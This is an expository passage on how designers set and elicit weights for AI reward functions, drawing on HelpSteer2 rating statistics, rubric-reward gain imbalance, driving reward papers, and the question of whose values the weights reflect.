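People often know their weights when they choose for themselves among familiar options, or when they have learned a rule from feedback. Designers of AI systems are often in neither position. When Mu and colleagues asked people to rank replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favored replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. They may have rightly cared about getting help to the user but not thought about users in other countries.

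The wording of the question matters at least as much as it does for cars and apartments. Booth's participants knew the goal but rated how good each situation seemed, while the computer needed numbers that would still make sense after 200 of them were added together. Asking people to compare whole outcomes avoids this problem, because they can say that a safe landing is better than a crash without working out what each second of the flight is worth. Mu and colleagues' fitted weights and the preferences between video clips both rely on such comparisons. But comparisons show which outcome is better, not by how much, so they may not determine the size of a crash penalty unless people also compare risks.

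Ranges are a particular problem in training because the model's outputs change as it improves. In HelpSteer2, coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4, and their standard deviation was about half that of helpfulness ratings (0.65 versus 1.27). If both attributes had the same weight per point, helpfulness would therefore affect the reward about twice as much. In an earlier version of the data, which used answers from weaker models, coherence varied more and predicted helpfulness better. If the developer rescales the scores to each new batch of answers, fixed weights will imply different trade-offs at different stages of training, as the job seeker's weights would have when her pay range shrank.

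The model that marks the answers can also change how much each item counts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rubric rewards in which the score for each item is the marking model's confidence that an answer meets it. They defined an item's gain as the average score of answers that truly meet the item minus the average score of answers that don't. The item's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, so an item with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as an equally weighted item with a gain of 10. For one marking model, gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

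Fan and colleagues found that limiting extreme differences in score worked better than rescaling the scores so that all gains are equal. When they used the true answers to rescale the scores, the share of answer groups that the reward put in exactly the right order fell from 75% to 70% on one dataset and from 15% to 12% on another. Rescaling an item with a small gain also magnifies the errors in its scores. Fan and colleagues defined the right order by the number of items each answer met. They therefore assumed that all items matter equally, and their results can't be used to tell whether unequal weights would be better.

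Even perfect weights cannot correct scores that measure the wrong thing. People who rated answers for HelpSteer2 agreed much more about helpfulness (a kappa of .79) than about coherence or complexity (.43 for both), so weights on coherence and complexity partly amplify differences between raters. In Mu and colleagues' study, the largest language model marked the simple statements about answers correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest did so 44% of the time. Some objectives may also be missing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) argues that designers who can't list every relevant attribute need to keep adjusting the incentives as the system and the world change.

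A related mistake is to reward a means instead of an end. Knox and colleagues found this in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers. One reward, for example, penalized lane changes, which usually makes driving calmer but also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Increasing the weight on this penalty would make the reward worse, even though making few lane changes may be a good predictor of safe driving in ordinary traffic.

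Whether a standard exists depends on what the weights are for. If physicians weight rubric items by how much each one improves patients' health, their weights are predictions. Researchers could in principle test them by following patients who received different advice, and replace them with better ones. But if the weights express how much delay a passenger should accept to avoid frightening pedestrians, researchers can't determine the correct number from outcomes. They can still check whether people hold that view consistently and whether it serves their purposes, in John and von Winterfeldt's sense.

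Many rewards mix judgments of fact with judgments of value. How often a car will crash at a given speed is a fact, while how many crashes to accept for a faster trip is a choice. If a developer collects only a single "importance" rating for speed, a low rating could mean that the rater thinks fast driving causes many crashes or that the rater cares unusually strongly about avoiding them. Better crash data should change the weight in the first case but not necessarily in the second, so the developer should ask about the two separately.

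When the weights express a choice, someone has to decide whose weights should count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that the right balance may differ between regions. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy for unsafe requests. Their score of 97.1 therefore measures how well the model follows that policy, not whether the policy requires too many refusals. The spacecraft study used the preferences of one expert, who was also one of the researchers, as its standard.

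Cleaning the data can change whose values it reflects without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of their samples because raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, and about half of all individual ratings did not reach the final dataset. This removed careless work and raised agreement. But as they acknowledge, people can also disagree because they prefer different things, and dropping those cases leaves the values of people who agree with each other. All the raters were in the United States, but a model trained on their ratings may answer people anywhere.

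Averaging everyone's weights would not be fair either. Suppose nine passengers give speed a weight of .8 and pedestrian safety .2, while one pedestrian gives them .1 and .9. The average weight for speed is .73, close to what the passengers wanted, although the pedestrian is the one the car might hit. A developer who counts the pedestrian's weights more heavily is making another choice about weights, and should state it openly so that the people it affects can object.
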